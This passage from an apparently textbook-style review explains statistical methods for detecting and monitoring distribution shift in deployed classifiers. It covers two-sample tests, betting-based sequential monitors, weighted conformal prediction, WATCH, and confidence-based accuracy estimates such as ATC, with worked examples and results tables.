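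Liu and colleagues also show that the domain classifier is a special case of MMD. If the kernel records only whether the classifier puts both inputs on one particular side of its boundary, the MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and ½. A confident correct answer and a lucky guess near the boundary count equally toward accuracy, which adds noise. Comparing the classifier's average scores on the two samples also uses its confidence. In their experiments, learned kernels detected differences more often than simple kernels or classifiers.

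### Why high-dimensional inputs are a problem

Even a good test loses power when most features have not changed. Suppose an input has d independent features with standard deviation 1, and the source and target means are a distance δ apart. With n inputs from each distribution, the squared distance between the two sample means averages δ² + 2d/n. The first term comes from the shift and the second from sampling noise. The evaluator can subtract the average noise, but the noise varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 2√(2d)/n. If δ stays the same, the number of inputs needed for a given power grows like the square root of d, so 100 times as many features require ten times as many inputs. An MMD test with a wide Gaussian kernel behaves in nearly the same way.

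For this reason, evaluators usually reduce each input to a short list of numbers before testing. *Principal components analysis* keeps the directions in which the source inputs vary most, and a random projection takes random combinations of the features. An *autoencoder* is a neural network trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it, and the compressed version can serve as the list. Any such reduction can discard what changed. For example, principal components analysis may remove faint noise because it contributes little to the overall variation.

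### Testing the model's own outputs

The model under evaluation already reduces each input to a few numbers. For a classifier, these are usually the probabilities of each class, produced by a final *softmax* layer. In *black-box shift detection*, the evaluator compares these outputs on the source and target samples, without training anything new or looking inside the model.

Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced the method for label shift, where the class frequencies change but the model's error rates within each class stay the same. Suppose a model labels 90% of cats and 90% of dogs correctly. If half of the images are cats, it predicts "cat" for 50% of them. If the share of cats rises to 80%, it predicts "cat" for 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of images. Under label shift, a change in the class frequencies is guaranteed to change the frequencies of the predictions, provided that the matrix of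 the model's rates within each class is invertible. A model that guesses at random fails this condition, because it predicts "cat" half the time regardless of the share of cats.

Covariate shift comes with no such guarantee. Suppose the photograph classifier is as confident on blurred images as on clear ones, and its softmax outputs have the same distribution on both. The jump from 20% to 70% blurred images then lowers its accuracy to 77.5% without changing the distribution of its outputs. No test on the outputs can detect this shift, however much data it uses, although looking at the photographs would reveal it. This failure occurs only when the model is overconfident on the unfamiliar images, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

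### *Failing Loudly*: the reference experiment

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on two image data sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They left the source images alone and changed the target images in ten ways:

- Gaussian noise at three strengths
- rotation, shifting and zooming, also at three strengths
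- adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier fail
- removal of images of one class
- medium rotation, shifting and zooming together with removal of one class
- medium rotation, shifting and zooming of a target that contains only one class.

Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the researchers repeated every test on five random splits of the data. This gives 300 cases for each sample size, from 10 to 10,000 target images. They used a significance level of 5% and applied a Bonferroni correction to the KS tests. For the MMD tests, they used the median distance as the kernel width and went no higher than 1,000 images because of the computation required. The table shows the share of cases that each method detected.

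| What the test compared | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Predicted classes | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Source or target | Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
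| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |

Tests on softmax outputs did best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. Reducing the outputs to predicted classes lost much of the information, since a model's confidence can fall without changing the predicted class. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, probably because half of the images had to be used to train it. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction. The KS tests may not match MMD on other data, because none of the ten changes was designed to alter only the relations between features.

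Detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 100 images, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 82% of the large shifts, 38% of the medium ones and 14% of the small ones. With 10,000 images, they detected all the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones. The weakest noise was the hardest to detect, at 10%. The tests detected the removal of images of one class in 7% of cases with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. When only 10% of the images had changed, the tests needed 1,000 images to detect the shift about half the time.

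### Which detected shifts are harmful?

Rabanser and colleagues also applied the tests to COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They used views from one half of the rotation as the source and views from the other half as the target. The tests detected the difference, and correctly found none when the researchers mixed the views at random. The shift was harmless, however, because the classifier was about as accurate on the target as on the source.

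"Failing Loudly" reports a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, which most users treat as random samples from one distribution. The examples that the domain classifier labelled most confidently included many sixes. Sixes in the training set slant slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference had little effect on accuracy.

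To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the few target inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target. If the model does much worse on these than on source data, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images gave a good approximation of the target accuracy.

However, the selected inputs are not a random sample of the target. In the photograph example, the domain classifier would select only blurred images. The model is right on 70% of those, compared with 77.5% of all users' photos, so the shift would look worse than it is. Labelling 100 random users' photos would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 4 points, precise enough to distinguish 77.5% from 90%. The selected inputs are more useful when only a small part of the target has changed. If 2% of users' photos were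 of a new kind, 100 random photos would contain only about two of them.

### Later comparisons of detectors

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated three of the tests in *Failing Loudly*, namely KS and MMD on raw pixels and KS on random projections. On average, their detection rates were within 3 to 5 percentage points of the originals. They also reported the two data sets separately, and the results differed greatly between MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every shift that combined altered images with missing classes on MNIST, but only about 60% of these shifts on CIFAR-10. The KS tests detected none of the adversarial changes to CIFAR-10, and MMD detected 7%.

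Tests on softmax outputs, which performed best in *Failing Loudly*, can miss even visible changes. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) compared them with tests on signals from inside the network. For each image, they recorded the signals along the connections of one layer, measured how far these were from the average for each class in the training data, and applied the same KS tests to these distances. When they blurred half of the MNIST images and drew samples of 100, the tests on softmax outputs detected even the heaviest blur only 5% of the time, compared with 92% for the tests on internal signals.

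The internal signals raised the average power across data sets and types of shift from 25% to 41% with 100 images, and from 59% to 80% with 1,000. The power also depended on the layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the last layer did slightly worse than the softmax outputs (45% against 46%), while a layer further from the output reached 54%. The internal signals did not improve detection of label shift, for which the outputs already contain most of the relevant information.

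*An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026) compares 36 methods on simulated tables with 2, 10 or 50 variables and between 50 and 1,000 rows in total. Unlike most such comparisons, it does not appear in a paper that proposes one of the competing methods. No method was best in every case. Methods based on distances between points were best at finding differences in means, while methods that link neighbouring points in a graph were best at finding differences in correlation. Performance typically fell as the number of variables rose, even though the researchers kept the total distance between the means constant.

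Because an evaluator rarely knows in advance what kind of change to expect, Stolte and colleagues suggest running several methods together. They found combinations of four to six methods that included a nearly optimal one in 90% to 95% of their scenarios. The evaluator would have to correct for the number of tests, which would reduce their power somewhat. It is also unclear how far these results apply to images or text, since the study used only simulated numerical data.

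Learned tests are still improving. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) introduces one that consistently outperformed deep-kernel MMD and domain classifiers on particle-physics data.

### What a p-value cannot say

A p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the size of the sample, so a trivial shift can have a smaller p-value than a large one. Suppose the share of blurred images rises from 20% to 20.2%, which lowers the photograph classifier's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. With a million images from each distribution, the p-value is about 0.0004. The jump from 20% to 70% lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, but a test with only ten images from each distribution would miss it more than half the time.

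With very large samples, tests also detect differences that come from how the data were collected. Pullu and colleagues tested a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company. They divided it into 50 consecutive parts and altered a constructed label column in some of them. Their KS tests on this column and the features reported a change in all 50 parts, including the unaltered ones. Two identifier columns caused this. The comparison sample came from a different stretch of data and contained different identifiers, which produced a gap of about 0.20, while the real change produced a gap of only 0.06. Identifier columns would cause the same false alarms in a test for covariate shift.

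A faster, approximate version of MMD did much better on this table. Pullu and colleagues set its alarm threshold using parts they had not altered, instead of a p-value. The method then detected 80% of the parts with strong changes, with a false alarm rate of 3%. When the alterations affected less than 0.6% of the labels overall, it detected none.

*Equivalence tests* address the problem of trivial shifts by taking as their null hypothesis that the distributions differ by more than a stated tolerance. A small p-value is then evidence that the distributions are within that tolerance. With too little data, an evaluator fails to show that the inputs are similar, rather than concluding by default that nothing has changed. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for MMD and related measures, and *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) also tests for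 closeness rather than exact equality.

The evaluator still has to choose the tolerance, and a tolerance for MMD does not imply one for accuracy. For example, a change of file format can make two samples easy to tell apart without affecting accuracy. Because an equivalence test uses only the inputs, it also cannot rule out a conditional shift.

### Allowing for expected changes

Some changes in the inputs are routine. The test set for a camera system that runs around the clock has both day and night images, but a batch received at midnight has only night images. An ordinary two-sample test would report a shift every night. Making the test less sensitive would reduce alarms but also miss changes that matter.

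Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, let the user name a context variable, such as the time of day or the weather, whose distribution can change without counting as drift. The null hypothesis is that inputs with the same context have the same distribution in the source and the target. A night batch with many owls and wolves is consistent with this hypothesis if the source's night images also show them, but an owl in a daytime batch is not if owls occur only at night in the source.

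Cobb and Van Looveren's statistic is a weighted form of MMD. For each target context in a held-out set, it compares only source and target inputs with similar contexts, and it averages the results over the set. To get a p-value, they estimate the probability that an input with a given context belongs to the target, and use it to reassign inputs to source or target at random. Each shuffled data set then keeps roughly the original difference in contexts. Ordinary shuffling would not give a valid p-value, because it would mix day and night images and so remove the permitted change along with any other. The method requires every target context to occur in the source as well, but not the reverse.

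In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context caused ordinary tests to raise far too many false alarms, while the new test stayed close to its stated false-alarm rate. A simpler remedy is to select source inputs whose contexts match those of the target and then run an ordinary MMD test. This worked, though with less power, when the context was a single known number, but it raised too many false alarms when the researchers had to infer the context from the data.

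They also tested the method on ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into six broad classes, using the model's predictions as the context. The test correctly ignored changes in how often the model predicted each class. It detected changes in the kinds of image within one or two classes more often than an ordinary MMD test did, and the two tests were about equally powerful when three or more classes changed.

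A change declared acceptable can still be harmful, and the test will not detect it. If the developers in the photograph example named blur as the context, the test would miss the harmful jump from 20% to 70% blurred images. It would still check an assumption behind the weights of 0.375 and 3.5, because it compares blurred images with blurred images and clear with clear. A rejection would show that users' photos also differ from the test images in some other way, so weights based on blur alone may not be enough.

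## How can a deployed model be monitored over time for harmful shifts?

A two-sample test compares two samples once, but a deployed model receives new inputs every day. Suppose an evaluator tests each day's inputs at the 5% level for 30 days, and their distribution doesn't change. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the first false alarm comes after 20 days on average.

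Even when each day's data are pooled with all the earlier data, a standard confidence bound that is recomputed daily will be wrong at least once more often than its stated error rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) drew sequences of up to 1,000 random zeros and ones and recomputed a standard 90% lower confidence bound for the average as each sequence grew. At any one sample size, the bound was above the true average in about 10% of sequences, as intended. But the share of sequences in which it had been above the true average at least once soon exceeded 10%.

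With the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator would run each of the 30 tests at the 0.17% level. This makes each test less likely to detect a harmful shift, and the evaluator has to fix the number of tests in advance. If monitoring has no end date, the evaluator can give each new test a smaller share of the 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this produced looser bounds than the betting methods described below, because it ignores how much data successive tests share.

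### Two ways to limit false alarms

In *change-point detection*, the evaluator updates a statistic with each observation and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. A false alarm will come eventually, but the threshold controls how soon. The *average run length* is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* is the time from a real change to the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both. The daily test at the 5% level has an average run length of only 20 days.

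The alternative is a test that is valid at any stopping time. If nothing has changed, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most α, however often the evaluator looks at the results. This stricter guarantee usually makes detection slower.

### Testing by betting

Both kinds of monitor can use *testing by betting*, in which the evaluator bets imaginary money against the null hypothesis. Suppose the photograph classifier's error rate on the source is known to be 10%, and the null hypothesis is that its error rate on users' photos is no higher. The evaluator starts with wealth of 1 and labels users' photos one at a time. Each wrong prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.9, and each correct one by 0.9. With an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the evaluator cannot expect to gain.

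The evaluator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that this ever happens under the null hypothesis is at most 5%. This is because someone who stops on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at least 20 times the probability of getting there, and under the null hypothesis that expected wealth can't exceed the initial 1.

If the classifier gets 5 of the first 48 photos wrong, close to the 10% rate, the wealth falls to 1.9⁵ × 0.9⁴³ = 0.27. If it gets 11 wrong, close to the 22.5% rate after the shift to blurred photos, the wealth rises to 1.9¹¹ × 0.9³⁷ = 23.6, which is enough for an alarm. The evaluator may change the size of the bet at any time, as long as each bet depends only on past data.

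A long period without a rise in errors makes this test slower to detect a later one. After 200 photos with 20 errors, the wealth is down to about 0.002. If the error rate then jumps to 22.5%, the wealth takes about 145 photos to reach 20, compared with about 48 from a fresh start.

The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure avoids this by starting a new game with a wealth of 1 at every photo and adding up the wealth of all the games:

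M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (the factor for photo t), with M₀ = 0.

CUSUM, another classical procedure, uses the largest wealth instead of the total. With the Shiryaev–Roberts total, an alarm threshold of c guarantees an average run length of at least c. A threshold of 1,000 therefore keeps false alarms at least 1,000 photos apart on average. The game that starts when the error rate jumps reaches that threshold after about 110 photos. Raising the threshold to 10,000 multiplies the guaranteed run length by ten and adds only about 37 photos to the delay.

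### From changed inputs to increased risk

An evaluator could bet on the inputs alone, but the resulting alarm might concern a harmless change, like the rotated COIL-100 photographs on which the classifier stayed accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the risk has risen by more than a tolerance ε that the user chooses. Their null hypothesis is

R(f; Q) ≤ R(f; P) + ε.

One method uses labelled source data to compute an upper confidence bound U on the source risk. As labels arrive from the target, it updates a lower confidence bound L_t on the target risk that is valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerated increase in risk. If U fails with probability at most δ_S and L_t ever fails with probability at most δ_T, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

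One way to get L_t is to play a separate betting game against each possible risk m, multiplying that game's wealth by 1 + λ(ℓ − m) for each new loss ℓ. The photograph game above is the case of m = 10% and λ = 1. The lower bound L_t is the smallest m for which the wealth has not yet reached 1/δ_T. This assumes that the target risk stays constant. For a target that keeps drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another bound, which tracks the average risk since monitoring began.

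The tolerance and the uncertainty about the source both slow detection. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 source examples gave a U about 2.5 points above the measured risk. With the same margin and a tolerance of 5 points, the photograph classifier would trigger an alarm only when L_t passed 17.5%. If the true error rate is 22.5% and δ_T is 2.5%, detection takes about 460 labelled photos even with the best constant bet, roughly ten times as many as in the simple game against 10%.

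Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a small network trained on clean MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They fed it either clean digits or digits altered by motion blur, a zigzag line or translation (a change of position). Only translation consistently caused alarms, although people find it the least disturbing of the three. Five retrained networks gave the same result. For CIFAR-10, they monitored a model that outputs a set of possible labels, with an alarm if the set missed the true label too often. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused an alarm.

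Another simulation tested a pure covariate shift. One class formed a cluster at the centre of a circle, and the other lay along a third of the circle in the source data but around the whole circle in the target data. Logistic regression separated the source classes well with a straight line, but no straight line could separate the full circle from the cluster at its centre. The method detected the increase in error after a small number of labels.

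Averaging over the whole deployment can hide a recent problem. If the photograph classifier ran at 10% error for 1,000 photos before the rate jumped to 22.5%, the average would take another 667 photos to reach 15%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test rejects. The average run length is then at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also applies change-point detection to harmful shifts, and its expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

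### Combining a few labels with many predictions

After deployment, often only a few inputs have labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the remaining inputs and correct its mistakes with the few true labels. At each time step, they estimate the risk as

(average synthetic loss on unlabelled inputs) + (average of true loss − synthetic loss on labelled inputs).

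The synthetic loss compares the deployed model's prediction with the second model's label. Suppose this gives the photograph classifier an error rate of 18% on unlabelled photos and 17% on labelled ones, but its true error rate on the labelled photos is 22%. The synthetic loss is 5 percentage points too low on the labelled photos, so the corrected estimate is 18% + 5% = 23%. The doubly robust estimator also adds a correction to a prediction, but here the labelled examples come from the target, so the method needs neither weights nor the covariate shift assumption.

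The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, because the labelled examples measure its bias. A good second model reduces the variance. Zhang and colleagues can also multiply both synthetic terms by a factor η, chosen from past data, to rely less on a weak second model. They use the resulting estimates in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of guarantee on false alarms.

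In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the total false-alarm budget was normally 25%, which is high for practical use. The first experiment added gradually increasing noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the true average risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none during the experiment. The deployed model could also provide its own synthetic labels. With a loss based on the model's confidence, this approach raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone.

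The second task was to monitor a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, which became harder at step 200. The average risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. With η fixed at 1, the average alarm time was 528 with the weakest labelling model and 461 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Choosing η adaptively reduced these to 509 and 450. The method therefore saved at most about 80 human labels and used thousands of synthetic ones. That is worthwhile if an expert has to provide each human label, but the method still needed hundreds of them.

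### Prediction sets under covariate shift

Evaluators can also respond to a shift by adjusting the model's stated uncertainty to match the new inputs. *Conformal prediction* turns a single prediction into an interval or set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. It uses a *calibration set* of labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For a numerical prediction, the evaluator finds the error size that about 90% of calibration examples stay within, then extends the interval by that amount on each side of the new prediction. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

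A covariate shift breaks this condition. Suppose a model estimates people's ages from photographs, and its error exceeds five years on 5% of clear photos and 30% of blurred ones. If 20% of the test photos are blurred, an interval of ±5 years contains the true age for 90% of the test set. Coverage drops to 77.5% on users' photos if 70% of those are blurred.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the interval with importance weights. For a new input x, calibration example i receives the share

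pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

and the new input receives the remaining share, which the method treats as an infinitely large error. The interval then extends to the error size that examples with 90% of the total share stay within. Under covariate shift with overlap and known weights, it covers the right answer with probability at least 90%. If the new input's own share exceeds 10%, the interval is infinitely wide, which is a useful warning that too few calibration examples resemble it.

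Tibshirani and colleagues tested prediction intervals under covariate shift on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test data to create a known shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the measured values without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratio of test to training density restored coverage to 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage had without a shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

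The exact guarantee no longer applies when the weights are estimated, although *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) credits Lei and Candès with an extension to approximate weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) builds on kernel mean matching to make the method practical. Even with exact weights, the 90% coverage is an average over inputs, so the corrected age intervals could contain the true age for 99% of clear photos but only 86% of blurred ones.

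### WATCH: adapting to some shifts and warning of others

Weighted intervals alone cannot show that P(y | x) has changed, so *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines them with a betting test. When the label for a new example arrives, the method computes a *conformal p-value*, roughly the share of calibration examples with an error at least as large as the new example's. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the method bets that they are not. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

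An unweighted version of this test, called a *conformal test martingale*, reacts to harmless shifts as well as harmful ones. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, such tests responded similarly to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. WATCH computes weighted p-values, weighting each calibration example by an estimated density ratio. Its null hypothesis is that P(y | x) has not changed and that the estimated ratio is correct. In the age example, the extra blurred photos would produce many large errors, but correct weights would account for them. If blurred photos then became harder for the model, the p-values would be too small and the wealth would grow.

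A second betting test examines only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts to estimate the density ratio with a domain classifier and updates the estimate as data arrive. The second test also helps to explain an alarm. If both tests detect a change, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme to correct. For a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, an example would be a much older group of patients. If only the main test detects a change, they diagnose a conditional shift, such as a new microbe that is unusually severe in children. But inputs and labelling can change together, and then both tests may detect a change even though the conditional shift is the real problem.

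Using data from a survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues created a covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 examples. The ordinary intervals became too wide, and the unweighted test raised an unnecessary alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10, WATCH raised no alarm when they altered the brightness of some images slightly or moderately, but it raised one when 70% of the images had the strongest alteration.

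They then measured how many examples each method needed to detect a conditional shift. The table gives the average delays when all methods used weighted intervals. The first two columns show tests with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two show change-point detectors with a nominal average run length of 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, test | Podkopaev and Ramdas, test | WATCH, change-point | Podkopaev and Ramdas, change-point |
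|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast in the first comparison but had little or no advantage in two of the three change-point comparisons. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas reacts only to an increase in the chosen risk (here, the rate at which intervals miss the answer), whereas WATCH can react to any lasting departure from evenly spread p-values, including one caused by more accurate predictions.

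WATCH can also fail to raise an alarm when accuracy falls. When the share of blurred photos jumps from 20% to 70%, the photograph classifier's error rate more than doubles, but with correct weights WATCH's null hypothesis would still be true. Users would get larger prediction sets but no alarm. Under WATCH's definition, a shift is harmless if the sets keep their stated coverage without becoming trivial, so an evaluator who cares about accuracy would have to monitor it separately.

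WATCH also depends on its estimate of the density ratio. In one simulation, a straight boundary could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, so a logistic regression domain classifier gave poor weights and WATCH raised an alarm. A neural network estimated the ratio well enough to avoid the alarm.

The limit on false alarms is approximate in practice because WATCH compares all new examples with the same calibration set, so their p-values are not fully independent. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore strictly covers only the first example after adaptation begins. To extend it, the evaluator would need fresh calibration data for every example, or a calibration set large enough to reproduce the true distribution of errors.

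### Monitoring text and images without labels

For text and images, it is hard to decide in advance what to monitor. A monitor for blur may miss a change in subject matter, and one that covers every kind of change may react slowly to each. In Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, the monitor revises its guess about what has changed after every observation. Each guess is a function f that should give higher values after the change, and the bet on the next input X_t pays

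f(X_t) − (average of f over a calibration set from before the change).

A Shiryaev–Roberts statistic accumulates the winnings. Because f depends only on past observations, revising it creates no systematic advantage under the null hypothesis. The calibration average is an estimate, so the guarantee on the average run length is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 calibration examples were enough in the experiments.

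Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing f. One was to train a classifier on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that each represent a text or image. Another was to have a language model generate yes-or-no questions about the data. When the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the language model generated questions about ambiance, and this monitor was the fastest practical one. When yellow bills or white crowns became more common in bird photographs, a combination of both approaches was fastest.

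They also examined clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, and doctors' edits to those notes, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much sooner than the fixed ones, and those using embeddings did best. The language model's questions showed that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content. Many of the rheumatologists reported that the update had improved the notes. The monitors had correctly detected a change, but only people's judgement of the notes could establish that it was at least partly beneficial.

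### What each method needs

| Method | Labels after deployment | Other requirements | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | A bounded loss and representative labels | The estimated risk may be wrong; late labels delay the alarm |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few at each step | Labelled and unlabelled inputs from the same distribution | The correction no longer removes the second model's bias |
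| Tibshirani and colleagues | No | Covariate shift, overlap and accurate weights | Coverage can fall without warning |
| Prinster and colleagues | Yes | Accurate weights and a large calibration set | False alarms become more likely |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | A separate calibration set from before the change | Old and new data may look alike, or false alarms may increase |

Representative labels are often the hardest of these to get. If the developers learn the correct answer only when a user complains, the labelled photos will include far too many of the model's mistakes, and the monitor may raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

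The guarantees also assume that examples are independent, or at least that past examples do not make the next error more likely than the null hypothesis allows. If a user uploads five nearly identical photos of a scene that the classifier gets wrong, the wealth in the simple game would be multiplied by 1.9⁵ = 24.8, enough for an immediate false alarm. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that conversations create similar dependence because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers. The evaluator could use only one randomly chosen photo per user, which would remove much of the dependence but delay a real alarm because there would be fewer labels.

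## Can accuracy on new data be estimated from the model's own outputs?

Labels from deployment are often scarce, and importance weights are hard to estimate for images and text. Several methods instead estimate a classifier's accuracy from the class probabilities it outputs, using labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The identification theorem of Garg and colleagues implies that each method must assume something about the labels. None can detect a change in the labels alone, because the outputs depend only on the inputs.

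### Average confidence

A classifier's *confidence* in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it chose. The classifier is *calibrated* if it is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. If it is calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy.

Calibration on the source doesn't guarantee calibration on the target. Suppose the photograph classifier has 90% confidence on every image and is right on 90% of the test images, so it is perfectly calibrated on the source. On users' photos its average confidence is still 90%, but its accuracy is 77.5%. This is a pure covariate shift with overlap, so correct weights would give the right accuracy. Estimating accuracy from average confidence fails here because it requires the chance of a correct answer to stay the same at a given confidence, while covariate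 shift only guarantees that it stays the same for a given input.

Neural networks tend to become less confident on unfamiliar images, but their confidence usually falls less than their accuracy. *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* attributes this to inputs too far from the training data, and adds a check that flags them. Another partial remedy, *difference of confidences*, subtracts the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy. This cancels overconfidence that is the same on both distributions, but not overconfidence that grows with the shift.

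### Average Thresholded Confidence

*Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, doesn't take the confidence values literally. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled source examples that it has not trained on.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of these examples with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Estimate the target error as the share of unlabelled target inputs with confidence below t.

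Suppose a model gets eight of ten test images right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.60. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) could use a threshold of 0.78, because two images fall below it and the model made two errors. On ten photos from users, the confidences are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55. Four are below 0.78, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence would give 79%, and difference of confidences 72%.

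The two test images below the threshold need not be the two that the model got wrong. ATC is exact whenever the number of mistakes above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it. The threshold is set so that these numbers are equal on the source data, and the method assumes that they are also equal on the target data. For the photograph classifier, suppose that 8% of clear images and 18% of blurred ones fall below the threshold. That matches the 10% error rate on the test set, but on users' photos ATC estimates an accuracy of 85% when the true accuracy is 77.5%.

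Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is right in a simple problem with two features. One feature always determines the label, while the other usually indicates the correct class but sometimes the wrong one. The classifier uses both, so it makes mistakes when the second feature indicates the wrong class and the first is weak. If the second feature is wrong more often in the target data, accuracy falls and ATC's estimate falls by the same amount. But if the target lacks inputs where the first feature is strong, ATC can overestimate accuracy, because some of the low-confidence correct predictions disappear while the high-confidence mistakes remain. The labelling rule stays the same, so reweighting with the correct weights would still work.

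The experiments covered image and text classifiers. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. All methods used *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen to improve calibration on the source data. This version of ATC replaces confidence with negative entropy, which also reflects how the model spreads probability over the other classes.

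| Data and shift | Average confidence | Reweighting on confidence | Disagreement between two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
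| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The reweighting method here was weak because its weights depended only on the classifier's confidence, which amounts to Mandoline with a single slice. If a classifier had the same confidence on every image, all these weights would equal 1 and correct nothing. The table therefore compares two uses of the same outputs and provides little evidence about weights based on the full inputs.

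ATC did worst on new subpopulations, where a model trained on some subgroups of a class has to recognise others. Its average error on four such data sets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. These shifts also violate overlap, so reweighting isn't justified there either.

### Agreement between models

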